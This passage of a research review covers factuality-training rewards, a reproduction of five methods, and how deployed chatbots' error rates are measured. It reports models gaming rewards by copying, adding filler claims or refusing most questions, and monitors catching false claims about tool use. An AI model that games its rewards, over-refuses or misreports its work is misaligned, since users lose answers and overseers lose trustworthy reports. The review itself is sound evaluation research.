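| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

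All three kinds of training raised the reward but made the answers less useful. The KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original behavior, kept copying at its original level but more than doubled refusals. The penalty for copying reduced copying as intended, but the model then refused most questions.

Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which credits a sentence only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. ASC also compares each sentence with all the others written for the same question, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every sentence its answer's advantage. GRPO hardly distinguishes good sentences from copied or empty ones. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, it made 76% of the good original ones more likely, as well as 72% of the copied ones and 59%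 of the empty ones.

The team tested ASC with four models on five collections. In the median case, the share of the model's own sentences without support fell by 38%, and the number with support rose by 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals fell in every case. Human annotators checked answers from one Llama model and found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported after training, down from 33.2% before. They preferred the ASC answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

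Both tests of a sentence's content seem necessary. Without the test for copying, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training. Without the test for empty sentences, its error rate on a set of questions from experts rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. But ASC treats a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. It also doesn't reward refusals, so the model refuses less often even when the passages don't contain the answer.

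### Rewards for whole answers, checklists and steps

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a whole answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They argue that partial credit lets a model raise its reward through changes in style that mislead the checker. On Qwen3-8B, this *binary reward* cut the share of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% after training with VeriScore as the reward. The binary reward is also two to four times faster to compute.

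In principle, an all-or-nothing reward favours short answers, since every extra claim is another chance to lose it. A refusal also gets the reward, because it contradicts nothing. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on a KL penalty to keep the model's answers detailed, and stop training if the score on any test of general ability drops by more than 10%.

The reward also doesn't penalize invented claims that the documents don't mention. Such claims may be common, since the search results in Song and colleagues' test contradicted only about one in sixteen unsupported claims.

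Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do the searching before training starts. Their method, KLCF, has the model answer each question eight times and checks the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for that question. The reward then combines three scores:

- the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly;
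- the share it gets right of the checklist items that it mentions correctly or contradicts;
- the average truthfulness of all its claims, as estimated by a small model trained on the verdicts from the Wikipedia check.

Tests on Qwen2.5-14B show why the reward needs both the checklist and the truthfulness score. Training with the truthfulness score alone raised the model's FActScore from 46.8% to 69.6%. But its recall on another collection fell from 0.66 to 0.37, and on a third collection its answers beat the original model's in only 37% of comparisons. Training with the two checklist scores alone raised that win rate to 95%, but FActScore rose only to 48.8%. Training with all three scores gave a FActScore of 61.2%, recall of 0.68 and a win rate of 94.6%. These win rates are less impressive than they look, because the original model had not been trained to follow instructions.

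Preparing the checklists and the small model takes about 20 hours, but scoring an answer then takes two seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore on the same equipment. The checklist can contain only claims that appear in at least one of the model's eight answers, so if none of them mentions the neighbouring towns, KLCF won't teach the model to include them.

A reward can also apply to the reasoning that comes before an answer. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) describes FSPO, a method that scores each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the supplied evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the usual reward for a correct final answer. It can also reverse the sign of a sentence's advantage. For example, if a poor answer has an advantage of −0.8, any sentence in it that the evidence entails gets +0.8.

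Training Qwen2.5-7B this way raised its accuracy at telling true answers from false ones on the HaluEval test from 48%, about the level of guessing, to 83%. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 36% to 76%, but the training included 8,000 mathematics problems, which probably explain much of that gain. Li and Ng report that FSPO also beat ordinary GRPO when both used the same training questions. The reward compares each sentence only with the evidence, not with earlier steps, so it doesn't test whether a step follows from its premises. A step that just repeats the evidence earns full credit, which could encourage the kind of copying that Pham and colleagues found.

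### Five methods reproduced

Most of these results come from the teams that designed the methods. Amatya and colleagues did the first independent reproduction of five such methods, rebuilding each one as closely as they could and repeating some of its original tests. They call the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* FactGRPO.

| Method | How it uses verdicts | Published result | Reproduced result |
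|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Learns from pairs of answers ranked by precision | Biography score 5.6 points above ordinary training; win rate 51.2% | 2.6 points above; win rate 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Learns from answers and sentences labelled good or bad | F1@100 up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points when retrained; up 2.7 with the released model |
| KnowRL | Rewards correct answers, refusals and factual reasoning | Accuracy on short questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7% |
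| FactGRPO | Uses the three-term reward | Biography precision up from 25.9% to 47.1% | Up from 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Adjusts the reward to what the model seems to know | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

None of the five reproduced completely. FLAME improved factuality, but the claim that it does so without making answers less helpful did not reproduce. FactAlign's released model beat the model it was built from, but the reproduction team's version, retrained without part of the original training data, got worse.

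KnowRL's result could be reproduced, but training had made the model less useful. The published accuracy counts only the questions the model answered. Before training, the model refused 10% of 500 questions and got nine of the other 449 right (2.0%). The released KnowRL model refused 93% and got two of the remaining 35 right (5.7%).

The reward encourages refusals. A correct answer scores 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds. In the team's runs, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2% with the published settings, but rose to at least 97% when the team skipped an initial round of supervised training or used the learning rate in the released code.

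Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored long answers with VeriScore. In the columns marked "relevant", a claim counted in the answer's favour only if it was both supported and relevant.

| Method | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Relevant, biographies | Precision, general questions | Relevant, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
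| No training | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

The gains over the original model almost disappeared. Only two were statistically significant, both on biographies after removing irrelevant claims. One was FAITH's higher precision, which is meaningless because its biographies had shrunk from 274 words to about three. The other was a 0.017 rise in FactGRPO's F1@K.

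FactGRPO also lost 18 points of accuracy, and FAITH lost 25, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Almost all of that loss happened during supervised training, before the reward was used, so the reward probably didn't cause it.

About two fifths of the long answers contained filler claims, except with FAITH. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the factual term of the reward. The model was trained without the relevance term, but when the team retrained it with that term, the reward still rose with the number of filler claims.

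This shows that the reward fails to discourage filler, but it doesn't show that training made the model write more of it. FactGRPO had filler in 36% of its biographies, the lowest share of any method that wrote long answers. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision on biographies by four points, compared with seven for the untrained model.

The team running the shared test trained one fairly small model once with each method, and adjusted only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. FactGRPO had 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and the team had predicted that its gain would be far smaller than the published one. They also had to replace several parts that the original teams hadn't released, and only one of those teams had answered their questions. The test is therefore good evidence that these methods don't give easy gains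 in small training runs, but it shows little about what full training can do.

### How much VeriScore's settings matter

Amatya and colleagues also examined VeriScore itself, and found that choices about how to score the answers often mattered more than how the model had been trained:

- **Evidence source.** Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, and changed their order. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web did.
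- **Relevance.** Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 11 to 15 points on general questions, where no method except FAITH had moved it by more than four. On biographies it cost four to seven points, about the same as the largest change from training.
- **Target number of claims.** Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K on the same biographies from 0.44 to 0.33.
- **Answers without claims.** VeriScore gave these a precision of zero. Leaving them out raised FAITH's precision on general questions from 10% to 78%.

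Two runs of the same check on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. VeriScore also counted bare song titles as claims, and it gave one answer credit three times for calling someone a community leader or an activist in slightly different words.

To check VeriScore's verdicts, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its labels. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its precision figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The language model that judged relevance was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the true effect of filler is smaller than the filtered scores suggest.

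### How the remedies compare

The teams used different models, questions and measures, so their results can't be ranked directly. *Only Say What You Know* comes closest to a fair comparison, testing two of the rewards against *calibration-aware generation*, a method that doesn't use a reward. This method applies VeriScore to the model's reasoning and labels each step reliable if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to leave out or tone down anything that came from unreliable steps, and the model learns to imitate both the labels and the shorter answer. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this rewriting raised factual precision from 68% to 80%.

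The table shows the average VeriScore F1 on five collections.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Binary reward | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Reliability labels | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards raised Llama's score by more than six points, so the near-zero result in Amatya and colleagues' shared test is probably due in part to the short training used there. Neither reward made much difference on the two smaller Qwen models. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Chen, Asai and colleagues report for the binary reward on the same models, although they measured the share of false claims rather than F1.

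The reliability labels did best on all four models, but VeriScore supplied both the labels and the final scores, which gives this method an advantage. The method also shortened the Qwen models' answers by 56% to 63%. VeriScore doesn't show whether the missing parts were errors or details that a reader would have wanted.

ASC has the most convincing evidence of a real improvement, because Pham and colleagues measured copying, empty sentences and refusals directly, used checkers that weren't involved in training, and confirmed the main result with human annotators. But ASC only works when the model has passages to write from. For questions without them, the relevance term and KLCF's checklist address the right problem, since each rewards something that factual precision doesn't measure. Another team still needs to test both at full scale.

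Amatya and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy, crediting only claims that are both supported and relevant. In the burglary example, the five claims about the river would then count toward the total but earn no credit, and the first term of the reward would fall from 0.67 to 4/11, or 0.36. But relevance is hard to judge. If 45% of the claims that a judge removes are in fact relevant, as in the human check, the reward would also teach the model to leave out things readers asked for.

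## Claim checking in deployed systems

Researchers chose the questions in most of the tests so far. How often ordinary users get a false claim depends on what they ask, and usually only the company that runs a chatbot can see their questions. So the main evidence from real use is the companies' own measurements, although a few outside teams have checked commercial products on smaller samples.

### Two error rates for GPT-5

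For its August 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI ran four models with web browsing on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model, which could also search the web, extracted the claims from their answers and checked them for major and minor errors. OpenAI reports the results in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
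|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main (fast) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The first rate counts wrong claims, while the second counts answers with major errors. An answer with nine correct claims and one minor slip adds one wrong claim to the first count and nothing to the second, and an answer with five major errors adds five wrong claims to the first and one answer to the second.

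The figures work out to about 0.34 wrong claims per answer for gpt-5-thinking. If those errors were independent and every answer had the same number of claims, about 29% of answers would contain at least one. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor, or concentrated in a few answers, or both. The gap is larger for o3, which averaged more than one wrong claim per answer but made no major error in 78% of its answers.

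Shorter answers probably explain part of the 44% fall in answers with a major error. GPT-4o made about 7.8 claims per answer and gpt-5-main about 6.5, so the newer model had fewer chances to make a mistake. It also gave readers fewer correct claims.

This grader agreed with people on only 75% of claims. People judged only the claims it had already extracted, so the comparison doesn't measure how many claims it missed. The 75% may also understate the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers, because the sample probably contained more doubtful claims than normal traffic does. OpenAI's conclusion suggests that most of the disagreements were real errors that people had missed. If so, the grader flagged more than 12.5% of the sample, not counting the errors that people also caught, and no model in the table had an error rate much above that.

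### Newer models and harder prompts

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) again used representative prompts and found that GPT-5.2 Thinking did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news.

The news site Aigazine gives overall figures for the same test. GPT-5.2 Thinking had errors in 0.8% of its claims and a major error in 5.8% of its answers, while GPT-5 Thinking had 1.1% and 7.3%. In August, GPT-5 Thinking's rates had been 4.5% and 4.8%. If the site has the numbers right, the same model's claim-level rate fell by three quarters while its answer-level rate rose by half. An improvement in the model is unlikely to explain this pattern. The grader could have extracted many more small, safe claims, which would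 lower the claim-level rate without affecting the answer-level rate. The prompts may also have changed. Either way, only models tested together in one card can be safely compared.

In 2026 OpenAI switched to test prompts that are more likely to produce errors. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses three sets: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, uses the same three. OpenAI tested the main GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models only on the flagged conversations, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses only those.

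| Model tested | Prompts | Rates | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Flagged by users | Claims and answers | Claims 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's; 3% fewer answers with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | All three sets | Claims and answers | Significant improvement on GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Flagged by users | Answers | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 |
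| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | All three sets | Claims and answers | Error rates roughly 60% below GPT-5.5 Instant's |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Flagged by users | Answers | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The definitions changed along with the prompts. The 2025 cards count answers with at least one *major* error, whereas the May and August cards count answers with any factual error. OpenAI warns that the rates on these harder prompts don't show how common errors are in ordinary use. The table therefore supports the conclusion that each model made fewer errors than the one before it on difficult material, but it doesn't provide a newer figure to replace the 4.8% from August 2025.

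GPT-5.5's claims are reported to be "23% more likely to be correct" than GPT-5.4's, but the share of its answers containing an error is only 3% lower. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer. As an invented example, suppose the old model makes ten claims per answer, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 65% of its answers then contain an error. A claim that was already right 90% of the time can't become 23% more likely to be right, so the example assumes 23% fewer wrong claims, which means the new model's claims are wrong 7.7% of the time. If the new model makes about 12.5 claims per answer, about 63% of its answers contain an error, a 3% reduction. Readers would get about 2.5 more true claims per answer and almost exactly as many false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether they wanted the extra claims.

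The flagged conversations also favour new models. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that a test built from existing failures should give any new model a small advantage, and so doubts that the result shows a general improvement. If both models answer the prompts afresh, GPT-5.4's chance errors needn't create this advantage. But if GPT-5.4 had a lasting misconception, the set would contain many conversations about it and few about misconceptions that only GPT-5.5 has. The July and September cards add a second measure, how often the model repeats the specific error that a user flagged, which has the same weakness.

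Outsiders can't easily resolve such doubts. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Other developers also measure different things. Anthropic tests its Mythos 5.1 model on factual questions without letting it look anything up, and reports how often it answers correctly, answers incorrectly or abstains. The model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. These results help readers judge when a model guesses, but they can't be converted into a rate of wrong claims in long answers.

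### Counts by outside researchers

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examines 400 real conversations and finds at least one hallucination in 163 (40.8%). Most of the hallucinations conflicted with known facts. The rate was 60% for conversations that began with mathematics or with dates and times. A conversation is a larger unit than an answer, so the same model would score worse on this measure than on either of OpenAI's.

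In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), the chatbots had to answer from documents the researchers supplied. Twelve of the 40 answers contained a hallucination: six of ChatGPT's 15, four of Gemini's ten, and two of 15 from NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages in the user's documents. With so few answers, NotebookLM's lower rate could be due to chance.

The errors were clustered in 30% of the 40 answers. Gemini averaged four per faulty answer, NotebookLM three and ChatGPT 1.5, for a total of about 31. If those errors had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 54% of the answers. The clustering supports the same explanation for the gap between OpenAI's two rates. It also gives a reader who finds one error in an answer good reason to check the rest of it, although the paper notes that checking may cancel out the time saved by using the tool.

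The definition of an error can change which model scores better. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) uses expert-written questions to test systems that search legal texts before answering, and reports hallucination rates for both claims and answers. GPT-4 often had slightly lower overall rates than GPT-5, but GPT-5 was consistently better on the strict versions of the measures, apparently because it made fewer claims that directly contradicted the evidence. A lawyer may care more about the strict rate, since a claim about the law that the retrieved passages contradict is more dangerous than one they merely fail to confirm. Questions containing a false assumption produced some of the highest answer-level rates, because many systems accepted the assumption instead of correcting it.

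### Medical sources and patient records

Medical answers often come with references, which help only if the cited pages support the statements. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, built SourceCheckup to test whether they do. It splits an answer into statements, downloads the cited pages and has a language model judge whether they support each statement. The model's verdicts matched those of a panel of doctors about 88% of the time.

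The team applied SourceCheckup to seven models, using 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the references they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half the answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements occurred independently, that share would be reached with only two statements per answer, so they also seem to cluster in certain answers. Some of the unsupported statements may still be correct, but patients can't confirm them from the cited pages.

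Hospitals have a different source of evidence, the patient's own record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a summary of a hospital stay into simple statements and checks each one against the patient's notes. It is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' method of the same name. To test the system, clinicians labelled more than 13,000 statements about 100 patients.

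VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined labels on up to 92.7% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact therefore outperforms the average clinician at this task. But the comparison favours VeriFact, because combined labels contain fewer mistakes than one clinician's labels. Two clinicians who were each right 94% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on only about 89% of judgements with two possible answers. Individual clinicians could be as accurate as VeriFact or slightly better.

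If 92.7% of verdicts are correct, a summary with 30 statements would get about two wrong ones. A clinician could review only the statements that VeriFact rejects, which is much quicker than rereading the whole record, but would still miss any false statements it accepts. VeriFact would also pass a summary that left out a serious allergy if the statements it did include matched the notes.

### Research reports with citations

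"Deep research" tools search many pages and write a long report with a citation after most statements. A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it, and false even if its citation does. Suppose a town had 150 burglaries in 2024. If the report gives that figure but cites the council's page on street lights, a checker that reads only the cited page will reject a true claim. The same checker will accept a false claim of 105 burglaries if the report cites a newspaper that misprinted the figure.

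Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) audited commercial search and research tools in *DeepTRACE*. They split each answer into statements and checked each statement against every source the tool listed, not just the one it cited there. When the cited source does not support a statement, another listed source sometimes does, which means the tool had the evidence but attached the wrong link. In other cases, none of the listed sources supports it.

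Citation accuracy, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, ranged from 40% to 80% across the tools. A large fraction of statements had no support in any listed source. The research modes could cite sources thoroughly, but their reports on debated questions remained one-sided, which checking each cited claim would not reveal.

DeepTRACE's results don't show how many claims are false, because it compares statements with the tools' own sources. OpenAI's grader instead checks whether a claim is true, using any evidence it can find, so GPT-5.2 could still cite sources poorly despite its error rate of under 1%.

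### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a claim checker that uses a logic solver. The feature, called Automated Reasoning checks, became generally available in August 2025 and is part of the safeguards in Bedrock, Amazon's service for building applications on language models. A customer uploads a document of rules, such as a company's leave policy, and a language model translates it into variables and logical formulas. The customer can inspect, test and correct these before using them.

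When a chatbot later answers a question about the policy, a language model translates the question and answer into the same variables, and the solver tests them against the rules. Suppose employees get parental leave only after a year of full-time work. If an employee has worked for eight months and the chatbot says they qualify, the solver finds a contradiction and can identify the rule that the answer breaks. If the employee hasn't mentioned how long they have worked, the answer may or may not be right, and the check can report what it depends on.

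This design avoids two difficulties that VeriCoT faces with open-ended reasoning. The premises come from one document that the customer has approved, and a person can correct its formalisation once instead of reviewing a new one for each answer. The translation of each answer can still be wrong, and so can the uploaded policy.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". That is a best case, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the check accepts bad answers and how often it rejects good ones. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless et al., 2025), also from Amazon, describes a system that translates each statement several times and compares the results. It reports soundness above 99%, meaning that the system almost never certifies an invalid statement. But a system can achieve that by certifying very little. A convincing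 outside test would use policies that Amazon had not seen and count the correct answers that failed the check.

### Errors that leave no trace in the rates

A measured error rate includes only the errors the checker detects. OpenAI uses its own models to grade its own models, and both search the same web. If a chatbot repeats a mistaken claim about street lights from a council's press release, the grader may find the same press release and accept the claim. Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are wrong and the grader accepts two fifths of those. The reported error rate would be 3%, and training the model to satisfy that grader could lower it further without removing any of the errors the grader misses.

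Web searches also can't check what a chatbot claims about its own work, such as that it read the police statistics before answering. OpenAI uses monitors that read the model's private reasoning to detect such false claims. In samples of real traffic, the monitors classed 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. This category includes invented facts and citations as well as false reports about tools. OpenAI later acknowledged in the July card for GPT-5.6 that its judge for invented facts has lower precision, so some of the cases it flags are false alarms.

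The rates don't measure harm either. A wrong dose can injure someone who follows it, while a wrong film date rarely matters. A grader that labels errors as major or minor still has no information about what the reader did next. Testing medical, legal and financial questions separately helps, because mistakes there are more likely to cause harm. On those questions, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, made over 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and roughly 30% fewer on the other two sets.

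The conversations that users flagged come closest to evidence from readers, because someone noticed and reported each error. The set therefore leaves out errors that readers believed.
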